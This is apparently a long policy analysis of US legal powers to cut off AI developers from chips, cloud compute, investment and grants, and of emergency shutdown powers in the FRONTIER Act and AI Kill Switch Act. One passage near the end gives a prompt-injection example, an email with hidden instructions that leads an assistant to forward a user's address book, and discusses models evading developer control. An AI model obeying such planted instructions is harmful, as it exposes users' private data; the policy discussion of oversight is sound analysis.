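The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, but the bill is not in that group and has not become law. It would let Commerce require a licence for remote access to controlled equipment if that access could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. This would remove most of the doubt about the November rule.

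The OVERWATCH Act is partly a response to how easily licensing policy can change. In January 2026, BIS ended its presumption of denial for licences to sell Nvidia's H200, a fairly advanced chip, to China and began reviewing applications case by case. Nvidia had nevertheless stopped selling H200s there by November. Congress would struggle to use the bill's veto over such sales, because a joint resolution needs either the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. A President is unlikely to sign a resolution blocking a sale that the President's own department wants to approve.

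Investigators often learn too late that a chip has moved. Location checks would help with that, but they wouldn't switch off a chip found in Shenzhen. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) quotes a warning from the chip industry's trade association that the required technology is "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

None of these bills would let an official cut off an American developer.

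### Subsidiaries and the 50 per cent rule

A blacklist that works by name misses subsidiaries it doesn't list, as it missed Inspur's for two years. BIS's affiliates rule would extend the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies, adding their shares together. If two listed companies each owned 30 per cent of a laboratory, the rule would cover it, but it would not cover a laboratory whose only listed owner held 49 per cent. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) explains that ownership through other companies also counts.

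The rule was in force for six weeks and has been suspended since. When the United States and China extended their trade truce, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the suspension until 10 January 2027. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the rule closes a dangerous loophole, though a government may reasonably accept one risk to reduce another. Suppliers are left checking who owns their customers without knowing whether the rule will apply next month.

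The remote-access rule is narrower in scope but handles subsidiaries better. It depends on where the ultimate parent is headquartered, so a Chinese developer's Singapore subsidiary counts as Chinese even if neither company is on a list. This also means the rule treats a harmless Chinese company the same as a military supplier.

### Does cutting off compute work?

Smuggling has weakened the chip controls, but nobody knows by how much. In 2025, Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The chips went to many buyers, but 140,000 H100s in a single cluster could perform 10²⁶ operations in four weeks.

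Prosecutors have found only a small part of this smuggling. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced a guilty plea in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, or about 5,000 chips at roughly $30,000 each. A year later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators he now believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled, according to PBS News.

Zhipu's record is the most direct evidence about a listed AI developer. As the company had predicted, its listing didn't stop it from building models. In July 2025, six months after the listing, it released GLM-4.5, which has 355 billion parameters, uses 32 billion of them for each token, and was trained on about 23 trillion tokens. By the formula given earlier, that training took about 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations. In January 2026 Zhipu released an image model that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei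 chips.

It may still have slowed Zhipu down. Training GLM-4.5 took less than a twentieth of the 10²⁶ operations that American bills use to define the frontier, and Zhipu might have trained a much larger model with free access to chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip ban, not money. His statement is good evidence that the controls hurt, because Chinese executives have more to gain by calling them useless.

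A developer could still train a model the size of GLM-4.5 under the new rental limit. At the same speeds as before, 750 H100s could repeat that model's training in under eight months. WilmerHale calls the limit notably low, since the diffusion rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. The limit is low for a cloud business, but it is enough for a developer that trains efficiently.

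Critics argue that controls also build up China's own industry. The Townhall column, by a former congressman, compares them with a 1998 law he voted for, which treated commercial satellites as weapons and led foreign manufacturers to design "ITAR-free" satellites without American parts. He adds that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. The satellite example is a serious warning, but the Huawei figure is weaker evidence, because a count of chips doesn't measure their speed and American companies were bound to lose sales in a market their government had partly closed. China would probably have supported Huawei even without the controls.

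This evidence is only a rough guide to what would happen to Larkfield. China has its own chipmakers and a government that wants the controls to fail. An American developer has neither, and its executives, bank accounts and data centres are subject to US courts. A cut-off would probably work much better against Larkfield than it has against Zhipu, so a mistaken one would also do much more damage.

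### Other customers, and milder measures

An order can reduce the harm to a developer's customers by stopping only training and leaving the chips that process customers' requests running. Training is getting harder to distinguish from serving customers, because in reinforcement learning a model generates huge numbers of answers as part of its training.

The harm can also reach people who never use the developer's model. If a data centre in Thailand keeps serving a Chinese company without a licence and BIS stops the data centre's next shipment of chips, the data centre's Thai customers also go without the computing power those chips would have provided.

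The November rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and posts. A Chinese online shop can therefore rent any number of chips abroad to decide which shoes to show a customer, as long as the supplier reports the arrangement. The exemption excludes systems that generate new content, so the shop would lose it if the same system also wrote descriptions of the shoes.

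At least three measures are milder than a complete cut-off. One is a cap on how much compute the developer may use. If an order cut Larkfield from 40,000 rented H100s to 8,000, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 16 months instead of 97 days, but the company could still serve some customers.

Licensing lets officials review each purchase or contract separately. BIS did this with the H200, and it promises case-by-case review for data centres that serve Chinese companies. This allows fine distinctions, but it also gives officials a chance to be arbitrary each time the developer applies.

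The simplest restriction is a delay. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked Congress in November to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a frontier model to help train the next one, The National reported. He also said that Anthropic was delaying training its own next model by at least six weeks to improve security. A waiting period for every frontier developer doesn't require anyone to choose a target, but it can be expensive. At $2 an hour per chip, 40,000 idle chips would cost Larkfield about $173 million in rent over 90 days, unless it used them to serve customers.

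## How would a restricted developer lose access to funding?

US officials can stop giving a developer grants, and they can forbid Americans to invest in many Chinese developers. They have no general power to forbid Americans to invest in Larkfield or lend to it. Any funding ban works more slowly than a cut in cloud services, because a developer can keep spending the money it already has.

| Source of money | If the developer is Chinese | If the developer is American |
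|---|---|---|
| Private investment by Americans | The Treasury bans some deals and requires notice of others | No general power to stop it |
| Private investment by foreigners | Mostly beyond US control | The government can review a deal, and the President can block it |
| Shares on a stock exchange | The Treasury can ban Americans from trading them | No equivalent ban |
| Loans and bank accounts | Sanctions can cut off both | Sanctions need a foreign link |
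| Grants | US agencies give few | The agency can refuse, or attach conditions |

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), whose review led to the order against Ralls's wind farms, reviews foreign investment in American companies. It could keep a foreign state's fund from investing in Larkfield. But under the law, CFIUS assesses what the investor might do with its stake, so it is poorly suited to restricting a developer whose own model is the danger.

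### Investing in Chinese AI

The most detailed rules are the US Treasury's outbound-investment regulations, known as Part 850, which took effect on 2 January 2025. The Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* argues that, besides cash, American investors bring management advice, contacts and prestige, which help a start-up hire and raise more money.

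The rules apply to deals with a "covered foreign person". Under the US Treasury's definitions, this is usually a company that works on certain technologies and has its headquarters, main place of business or incorporation in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau. A company anywhere else also counts if Chinese citizens or companies own at least half of it. A parent company counts if such companies account for more than half of its revenue, profit or costs.

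For AI, the rules then sort deals into three groups.

| The developer's AI system | What the investor must do |
|---|---|
| Took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, or more than 10²⁴ using mainly biological sequence data; or is only for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or the developer intends such a use | Stay out: the deal is banned |
| Took more than 10²³ operations; or its design allows those uses among others; or the developer intends it for cybersecurity, digital forensics or controlling robots | Notify the Treasury within 30 days of completing the deal |
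| Anything else | Nothing |

A deal in the second group is banned if the developer is on the Entity List or one of several other US lists. Training Zhipu's GLM-4.5 took about 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations by the earlier estimate. If only compute counted, an American could have bought a private stake in Zhipu and filed a notice, but the deal would be illegal because Zhipu is on the Entity List. The 10²³ threshold is very low. That much computing costs about $187,000 at $2 an hour per chip, which many small start-ups can afford.

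Investors have to classify each deal themselves, without advance approval from the government. The US Treasury judges them on what they knew and what they could have learned through "a reasonable and diligent inquiry". Officials consider the questions an investor asked, the written assurances it got or tried to get, and whether it checked public records and commercial databases. They treat evasive answers from the developer as a warning sign, and an investor that avoids asking can't use its ignorance as a defense.

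The maximum civil penalty is $377,700 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under The Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026). Someone who breaks the rules wilfully can go to prison for up to 20 years, and the US Treasury can force an investor to sell a banned stake. National Law Review's *Treasury Announces First Civil Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) describes the only penalty announced by early October. A Chinese fund controlled by Amidi, an American company, had invested $92,478 in a Shanghai robotics developer. The investment was apparently legal, but Amidi was penalised $200,000 because the Treasury wasn't notified.

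In 2024 the US Treasury expected about 318 filings a year, or more than 550 over 21 months. It received only about 100 notifications in the first 21 months, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). The rules may have deterred investors, or American money may already have been leaving Chinese technology. Some investors, like Amidi, may also not have filed. The count can't distinguish between these explanations, so it is weak evidence that the rules reduced Chinese developers' funding.

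### From thresholds to a flat ban

Part 850 is based on emergency powers. In December 2025 Congress gave the programme its own statute, the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act), which HSF Kramer's *codifying the outbound investment security program* (2026) describes as express authorisation. The Act adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro to the countries covered, and lets the Treasury add technologies that "enable the military, intelligence, surveillance, or cyber-enabled capabilities" of those countries. Mondaq's *COINS Act Codifies And Expands Outbound Investment Rules* notes that this leaves the Treasury a lot of discretion, though a US court would probably accept the phrase as enough guidance.

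The Treasury used that discretion on 22 October 2026, when it proposed to ban covered investments in any covered foreign person that develops an AI system. (The proposal calls AI "super intelligence", as a September executive order requires.) Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) explains that the proposal would remove the compute thresholds, the tests based on use and the notification option for AI. A company that builds a product on somebody else's model would count as a developer if it "enhances or extends the capability" of that model. The law firm expects the ban to cover most companies based in China that sell anything with AI in it.

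In 2024 the Treasury considered covering the whole AI sector but rejected the idea because it would cost the US economy much more and would include ordinary commercial products. It now argues that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient to distinguish advanced models". There is a real case for this change. Efficient developers can do a lot with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, and Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, says that capital can speed up military technology as surely as a transfer of technology can (quoted in Wiseman and Tang, 2026, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*).

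A flat ban also gives officials less room to favour some Chinese developers over others. But it doesn't distinguish dangerous developers from harmless ones, so a government can use it only if it is willing to lose the whole group. No government would treat its own AI industry that way. If the Treasury is right that no threshold works, the FRONTIER Act has the same problem and can't solve it by banning everyone.

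The proposal would also cover any company, anywhere, that a Chinese person can direct by contract or otherwise. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) links this provision to Manus, a Chinese start-up that moved to Singapore. The Treasury struggled to justify reviewing an American fund's investment in Manus.

Officials would still have some discretion. National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes Expansion of the Outbound Investment Program* (2026) reports that anyone could confidentially send the Treasury evidence that a company is covered, and that the Treasury might publish a database of such companies. Officials would also consider whether an investor had taken account of any assessment they had given the investor. Few investors would go ahead after officials told them a company was covered, even if the assessment was wrong, so a company could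 lose its funding because of a competitor's tip, without anyone formally designating it.

Comments on the proposal close on 7 December 2026, and the statute requires a final rule by 13 March 2027. Part 850 applies until the new rule takes effect, and the new rule would not apply to earlier deals, according to Dechert's *The Outbound Investment Net Widens* (2026).

### A $40 million stake in Quillon

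Suppose an American venture fund wants to pay $40 million for a tenth of Quillon, an invented company that makes software for warehouse robots. Quillon is incorporated in Singapore, where its staff and managers work. Its founders are Chinese citizens without US permanent residency. They own 60 per cent of the company and would still own 54 per cent after the deal.

The founders' majority makes Quillon a person of a country of concern despite its address. The fund must then find out how much compute went into Quillon's model. Quillon says the model has 30 billion parameters and trained on 11 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. That is between 10²³ and 10²⁵, which makes the deal notifiable, and the robots would make it notifiable anyway. If Quillon isn't on a US list and has no military plans for the model, the fund may invest but must notify the Treasury.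 If the fund breaks the rules, it risks a civil penalty of up to $80 million.

| Change to the deal | Current rules | October proposal |
|---|---|---|
| None | Allowed with notice | Banned |
| Quillon's model took 2 × 10²⁵ operations | Banned | Banned |
| Quillon makes only a small model (10²² operations) that writes product descriptions | Allowed without notice | Banned |
| Quillon is on the Entity List | Banned | Banned |
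| The founders own 30 per cent but control the company by contract | Allowed without notice | Banned |
| The fund makes an ordinary loan instead | Allowed without notice | Probably allowed |
| The fund waits and buys a few shares on a stock exchange | Allowed without notice | Probably allowed |

The third row is the hardest to defend on safety grounds. The last two show how much money the rules leave alone.

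### Shares that Americans may not trade

A separate list restricts trading in public securities. In November 2020 President Trump barred Americans from buying the securities of companies on an earlier Pentagon list, the one Xiaomi contested and was removed from. President Biden replaced the scheme in June 2021 with a Treasury list of "Chinese military-industrial complex companies", which started with 59 names. The Treasury can list a company that operates in China's defence or surveillance-technology sector, or that owns or belongs to one that does. Americans may not trade a listed company's public securities, though existing holders got a year to sell. Americans may still buy the company's products or bank with it.

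Being on this list also turns a notifiable private deal into a banned one. But a ban on private deals doesn't automatically cover publicly traded shares, so an Entity List company may be closed to American venture funds while any American can buy its shares through a broker. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) recommended using an expanded list alongside the outbound rules for similar reasons. It also called for restrictions on particular "bad actors" in AI as well as technical thresholds.

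Little good research exists on whether such listings cut off AI developers' funding, but the best-known cases suggest a short shock. Xiaomi's shares fell about 10 per cent on the first trading day after the US government listed it. SenseTime, a Chinese developer of facial-recognition software, went on the Treasury's list in December 2021, just before a planned share sale in Hong Kong. It postponed the sale, excluded American investors, and still raised about $740 million before the end of the month, close to its original target. Chinese state-backed funds were among the main buyers. Zhipu raised more than $500 million in Hong Kong in January 2026, a year after the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List.

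These companies might have raised more, or on better terms, without the restrictions. As with the chip controls, they had their government's support, so their experience is a poor guide to what would happen to an American developer. The clearest measured effect was on American companies. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) examines American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls. These suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value altogether, and their bank borrowing fell.

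### Loans and bank accounts

Part 850 covers a loan only if it gives the lender something like an owner's rights, such as a share of profits or a seat on the board. National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that the October proposal adds an exception for bank lending. The US Treasury would have to put a developer on its main sanctions list to cut it off from banks altogether. Listing freezes a company's assets and forbids Americans to deal with it. The British Treasury took a similar step against Bank Mellat.

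The Treasury could do this to Quillon if it met the criteria of a sanctions programme. Larkfield is much harder to reach, because emergency economic powers need a foreign link, and a dangerous model trained in Texas by an American company doesn't provide one. Being based in America isn't complete protection, though. After 2001 the Treasury used these powers to freeze the assets of American charities that it linked to foreign terrorists.

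An official might instead quietly suggest to Larkfield's banks that it is a risky customer. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court considered allegations that New York's financial regulator had pressed insurers and banks to drop the gun-rights group. The Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies in order to punish someone's speech. The ruling would help Larkfield if the official was punishing it for its public statements, but would help less if the official could show that the concern was about safety. A private conversation also leaves little evidence of the official's motive.

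### Grants and their conditions

A government has the most freedom with its own money. It can close a grant programme to large developers, and under existing rules an agency can bar an organisation from federal grants for misconduct, usually for up to three years, after notice and a chance to respond. It can also attach conditions to its funding. The main case on such conditions is *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that withheld 5 per cent of a state's federal highway money if people under 21 could buy alcohol there. The Court held that a condition must serve the general welfare, be clear enough for the recipient to know what it is accepting, relate to the purpose of the funding, not require anything unconstitutional, and not put so much pressure on the recipient that it amounts to compulsion.

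The Court wrote these tests for states, and judges apply them less consistently to private recipients, but the tests are still a sensible guide for drafting. If Larkfield gets a grant to study model security, the agency can require it to protect the model from theft. A condition that Larkfield "act responsibly" would be too unclear. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented in *Dole* because she thought a drinking age had too little to do with building roads. Larkfield could make the same kind of objection if a security grant required it to stop selling a shopping assistant.

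Speech has stronger protection. A 2003 law gave money to groups fighting HIV abroad, but only if they adopted a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some groups feared that this would alienate the people they were trying to help. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the condition by six votes to two, because it controlled what the groups said outside the programme and with their own money. An agency could therefore tell Larkfield what to write in a report that the grant pays for. It could not make Larkfield endorse the government's AI policy, or stop criticising it, as the price of the grant. (In 2020 the Court allowed the same condition for the groups' foreign affiliates, which have no First Amendment rights abroad.)

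Canada restricts some foreign research organisations by denying federal grants to researchers with ties to them. In January 2024 its government published a list of about 100 research organisations, mostly in China and the rest in Russia and Iran, that it linked to military or state-security bodies. Federal research funders refuse an application if the project aims to advance a sensitive technology, such as AI, and one of the researchers is currently affiliated with a listed organisation or receives support from it. A researcher with a post at a listed university can still get funding for work outside the sensitive areas, and can qualify for AI funding again by giving up the post.

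This list has much milder effects than any American list described so far. Researchers can check the names before they apply, and can end a disqualifying partnership themselves. The listed university is worse off, since it can lose partners without any say. An American version that denied AI grants to anyone working with Larkfield would barely affect Larkfield's budget, but could make academics reluctant to test its models.

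### A developer that pays its own way

Limits on funding work best as a safety measure when the danger would come from a developer's further growth. Larkfield earned $4 billion last year and spent $6 billion on AI, so without investors or lenders it would have to cut its plans. But at $2 an hour per chip, repeating its largest training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations would cost about $560 million, less than a seventh of its revenue. A run ten times as large would cost $5.6 billion, more than its revenue. A ban on new investment could therefore keep Larkfield near its present scale for a while without interrupting service to its customers, but it wouldn't reduce the danger from a model that can already break into power stations.

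Bexley, the laboratory with no revenue, would suffer far more. If it had $3 billion in the bank and kept spending $1.5 billion a year, it would close in two years, even if its model was the safer of the two. A developer inside a large company such as Google might hardly be affected, because the parent can pay for training out of its other profits. The restriction's effect would therefore depend on how a developer is funded. It might also reduce safety testing, since a company short of money may cut that before it cuts the product that brings in revenue.

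No bill now before Congress appears to restrict private investment in domestic AI developers, or lending to them, on safety grounds. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the AI Kill Switch Act limits where a developer's money comes from. The outbound investment rules come closest, though unintentionally. Read literally, Part 850 covers any entity that is at least half owned by Chinese citizens who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents, even one incorporated in California. If two Chinese graduate students started an AI company in Palo Alto, American investors could have to report buying a stake in it, or be barred from buying one. The COINS Act refers to "foreign persons", so the final rule may not cover such companies.

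## What limits do proposed emergency powers contain?

The two main US bills on emergency powers would apply to a developer's models but not to its chips or investors. The FRONTIER Act would give the power to the Secretary of Commerce, and the AI Kill Switch Act to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The FRONTIER Act contains many more safeguards, but it could prevent a developer from going to court for 45 days, while the Kill Switch bill would let the developer sue on the first day.

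Both bills are in House committees and will expire unless Congress passes them by 3 January 2027. Ted Lieu, the Kill Switch bill's Democratic sponsor, wants Congress to pass it before then, according to Broadband Breakfast. The FRONTIER Act looks less likely to advance that soon. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that one co-sponsor was pushing for a committee session in September and for new wording on containing models. Lori Trahan, a lead sponsor, is rewriting the bill so that it wouldn't override stricter state laws, but she had not released the new text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

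Democrats will control both chambers from January, with 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Most bills need 60 Senate votes, and National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* argues that this favours bipartisan proposals like these two. President Trump could still veto them, and overriding a veto would take 67 Senate votes if all 100 senators voted.

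The table compares the emergency powers in the texts that the US House of Representatives printed in July.

| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | A "covered incident" has already happened |
| Written finding | Facts and main reasons before a final order; a provisional order needs only a preliminary determination | A determination, with no duty to give the developer reasons |
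| Notice | Notice and a chance to respond and fix the fault, unless the risk is too imminent | None before the order |
| Measures | Suspending or restricting all or part of a model's development, release or internal use | Any proportionate action, including cutting off users or shutting the system down |
| Persons bound | The developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone with notice who acts in concert with them | The company that receives the order |
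| Duration | Up to 45 days, then up to 90 days at a time | No end date |
| Reconsideration | A hearing if the developer asks within 10 days; a request to lift the order at any time | A petition within 48 hours |
| Court review | District court in Washington, after a final order | Appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the order |
| Publication | Final orders, renewals and rescissions, with redactions | Not required, but the company must tell users where practicable |
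| Reports to Congress | A copy to four committees within 3 days, and a report every six months | A report on each order, with no deadline |
| Penalties | Up to $10 million a day; up to 10 years in prison for wilful violations | Up to $20 million a day; no criminal penalty |

Larkfield has revenue of $4 billion a year, or about $11 million a day, so it could not treat either fine as a routine expense. After 12 days, its fine under the FRONTIER Act would exceed the largest the EU could impose on it for refusing to withdraw a model.

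### How long would an order last?

Suppose the Secretary orders Larkfield to suspend its current model, and everyone uses all the time the bills allow.

| Day | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Provisional order takes effect | Order takes effect |
| 2 | | Last chance to petition the Secretary |
| 7 | | Secretary's time to answer runs out, and silence counts as refusal |
| 10 | Last day to ask for a hearing | |
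| 40 | Secretary must have held the hearing and decided | |
| 45 | Provisional order lapses, unless a final order replaces it | |
| 60 | | Last day to go to court |
| 135 | First final order lapses, unless the Secretary renews it | Order still in force |

Larkfield could shorten the first stage of the FRONTIER Act by asking for a hearing at once. A provisional order lapses a week after the Secretary decides on the request, so the order would end by day 37 if the Secretary met the deadline. The Secretary would gain nothing by delaying the decision, because a final order has to come after it and while the provisional order is still in force. The Secretary also can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts. To keep the model suspended for a year, the Secretary would need a final order and three renewals, each with a new written finding based on the facts at the time.

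The hearing gives Larkfield more protection than American companies usually get. The Secretary must show it "all information" behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supports it. Section 8 makes no exception for classified material, so read literally, it would force the Secretary either to show Larkfield the intelligence or to do without it. European courts impose a similar choice in sanctions cases. A court might resist that reading, and officials would ask Congress to change the section. The hearing officer also works for the Secretary, so Larkfield would in effect be appealing to the official who suspended its model.

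The weakest part of the FRONTIER Act's design is court review of provisional orders. No court may review one until the Commerce Secretary issues a final order, so a provisional order that lapses without a final order would ordinarily never be reviewed. The Secretary could therefore impose an order much like the June 2026 one against Anthropic, which lasted 18 days, without having to defend it in court.

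An exception covers claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. It doesn't clearly cover a claim that the Secretary used a valid power to punish a developer's speech, the kind of claim Anthropic won in California. Judges are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims, but this statute might only delay such claims, and Larkfield could lose many of its customers in 45 days.

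The Kill Switch bill lets Larkfield challenge an order directly in the appeals court but sets no deadline for a ruling. The same court upheld Anthropic's supply-chain designation more than six months after the Pentagon issued it. The bill also has no rule for lifting an order. If Larkfield repaired the model in the third month, the deadlines to petition the Secretary and to challenge the order in court would both have passed. Larkfield could only ask for the order to be lifted, and perhaps sue under general administrative law if refused. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, requires the Secretary to lift an order once Larkfield meets the order's stated criteria, and to answer any request within 14 days.

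Nobody knows in advance how long a repair will take, and an automatic end date could lift the restrictions on a dangerous model because an official missed a deadline. These are reasons to allow renewals, but as a defence of an open-ended order they don't explain why the Secretary's silence should count against the developer.

### What counts as an emergency?

The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". "Present" describes the risk, not the harm. If Larkfield's model could help someone build a weapon that takes three years to finish, the risk exists today, even though any deaths are years away. On this reading, every model that poses a catastrophic risk poses an imminent one, so "imminent" adds no further limit. A judge would probably try to give the word some effect, but could do so only after a final order.

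The drafters may have wanted this breadth. Once someone has learned from a model how to build the weapon, suspending the model doesn't remove that knowledge, so an official who waits until an attack is close acts too late. A better definition might require that the harm could become impossible to prevent before the ordinary procedure is finished.

The definition also leaves unclear whether help counts if other models can give it too. It covers help with weapons "that is not publicly available", but it excludes publicly accessible information only if people can get it from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. If the only other source of Larkfield's answer is a competitor's public chatbot, the help is arguably publicly available, but the exclusion doesn't apply. Anthropic's main defence in June was that other companies' models could find the same software flaws, and the bill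 leaves open whether that defence would work.

The Kill Switch bill in the U.S. House of Representatives has the opposite problem, because it applies only after something has gone wrong. If a test shows that Larkfield's model can break into power stations, the Secretary of Homeland Security can't act until the model misbehaves outside testing. But that misbehaviour can be minor, because the bill counts the pursuit of any unintended goal as a "loss-of-control scenario". For example, an AI assistant might read an email containing hidden instructions and forward the user's address book to a stranger. This seems to count, because neither the developer nor the operator intended it, although it is closer to an ordinary security fault than to an AI escaping human control.

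Two other clauses limit the damage this wording could do. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and the order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which would rule out a shutdown over one address book. But the company must still report every such incident within 15 days, and an official who wanted a reason to investigate Larkfield could probably find one in those reports.

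### Evidence and the power to collect it

A final order under the FRONTIER Act needs a technical assessment only if the Secretary "has published methods bearing on the finding". Section 8 doesn't require the Secretary to publish any, so a Secretary who published none would never have to prepare an assessment. Requiring the Secretary to publish methods by a fixed date would solve this, though the first versions would be crude.

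Some of the evidence would come from private verifiers, licensed organisations that the largest developers would have to hire to assess how they manage catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary then decides whether to issue an order, which avoids most of the constitutional problems with letting a private body cut a developer off. Bexley, which has no revenue, would not have a verifier.

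The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the Act's rules, receive incident reports and license the verifiers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates this office in a single line of its definitions. That line provides no staff or budget. Section 8 also gives the Secretary no power to demand documents or enter a data centre before issuing an order. The Kill Switch bill does include powers to subpoena documents and testimony, investigate, and inspect a site to check compliance.

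The proposal's emergency powers would be exercised through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which has resource problems. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, has urged Congress to make sure CISA has enough people, technology and money. An underfunded agency is likely both to miss dangerous models and to suspend safe ones on weak evidence.

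Officials may also depend on employees to tell them what a developer has left out of its reports. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

### Who has to obey?

An order under section 8 binds the developer, its affiliates and their successors. It also binds anyone else who knows of the order and "acts in concert or participation" with them in the suspended activity. The wording closely follows the federal rule on court injunctions, which covers people in "active concert or participation" with a defendant. The bill omits the word "active", so a court might extend the order to people who give less deliberate help.

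Suppose Larkfield's cloud provider has seen the order. The provider is probably acting in concert with Larkfield if it keeps serving the suspended model to customers, but not if it only stores Larkfield's payroll records. The case is harder if the provider knows Larkfield is running something on 40,000 chips but can't tell whether it is the suspended model. A mistake could cost the provider $10 million a day, and only the developer has a right to an expedited hearing, so a cautious provider would close the whole account. An order against one model could then cut Larkfield off from computing altogether, although the bill gives nobody the power to order that directly.

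The Secretary could prevent this by specifying what providers must do, because section 8 allows orders limited to particular people, uses or channels of access. But the section doesn't require orders to be that precise about providers, and an official in a hurry may not think of it.

Section 8 defines which copies of a model an order covers more carefully than it defines whom the order binds. Unless the order says otherwise, it also applies to modified versions of the model and to later models that a developer trains largely on that model's answers. This would stop Larkfield from replacing a suspended model with one distilled from it. But the firm Tarn adapts another company's open model for hospitals. If the Secretary suspended the original, the order would apply to Tarn's version, though Tarn itself might not have to obey, because downloading a model and adapting it independently is hardly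 acting in concert with its maker. The hospitals couldn't easily tell whether they were still allowed to buy Tarn's version.

The Kill Switch bill binds only the company that receives the order, which avoids these questions but also makes the bill easier to evade.

### Does the bill close the other routes?

Section 8 would be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the President, could limit a developer's use or release of a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could rely on another law for this only if that law expressly referred to section 8. The developer could sue to stop an unauthorised order. These limits are the bill's most direct response to the June 2026 order.

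Whether section 8 applies depends largely on the reason the government gives. A future Secretary could cite the danger from foreign military intelligence, as Lutnick did in June, avoid the words "imminent catastrophic risk", and argue that section 8 doesn't apply. The clause covers actions based "in substantial part" on catastrophic risk, so a court could look behind the official explanation. But it would need evidence of the real reason, which is hard to find when officials are careful.

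The clause may also, perversely, make it harder to restrict a model over a grave danger than over a lesser one. An official who believes that a model could kill thousands of people must follow section 8, with its findings and deadlines, while one with a less serious worry can still use export or procurement law, which may require less. The drafters could fix this by covering all safety-based restrictions on a model, but they would then have to write exceptions for ordinary export licences and for the Pentagon's right to choose its suppliers.

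If Congress passed both bills as they stand, the FRONTIER Act could make part of the Kill Switch Act ineffective. A model that evades its developer's control can present a catastrophic risk, and the Kill Switch bill doesn't mention section 8 of the FRONTIER Act. The Secretary of Homeland Security might therefore be able to act only in less serious cases.

Congress can probably bind the President in this way. In *Youngstown* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a President's power is at its lowest when he acts against the will of Congress. A President might still claim authority as commander in chief if a foreign army were using the model.

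### Who should hold the power?

Both bills give the final decision to a cabinet member, whom the President can dismiss at any time. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must consult the Under Secretary, who is supposed to be the expert, but the Secretary appoints the Under Secretary and may ignore the advice.

Giving the power to a cabinet member has advantages. Voters can blame the President for a bad decision, the Secretary has access to intelligence, and one person can act within hours. But a President who is angry with Larkfield can press the Secretary to find an emergency, and may replace one who refuses. The orders against Anthropic in February 2026 are a reason to take this risk seriously.

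An independent commission used to be the standard remedy, but after the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on the President's power to remove officials, Congress can't count on being able to protect commissioners from dismissal. A commission could still help, because several people would have to agree and a member who disagreed could publish a dissent, as a minority on the Financial Stability Oversight Council can. Five people are also harder to pressure quietly than one. But a commission is slower, and a President who can dismiss all five members may be able to pressure them openly.

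A third option is to make the Secretary apply to a judge. Judges already hear urgent requests without the other side present, and some review secret evidence when the government wants a surveillance warrant. Under the ordinary federal rules, a restraining order issued without notice lasts no more than 14 days unless the judge extends it or the other side agrees to an extension, compared with 45 days under the FRONTIER Act. Judges know little about AI models, and at a hearing with only the government present they would mostly have to trust its experts. But having to show the evidence to someone the President can't dismiss would discourage the Secretary from bringing the weakest cases. If the danger could not wait even a few hours, the law could let the Secretary act first and go to the judge the next day.

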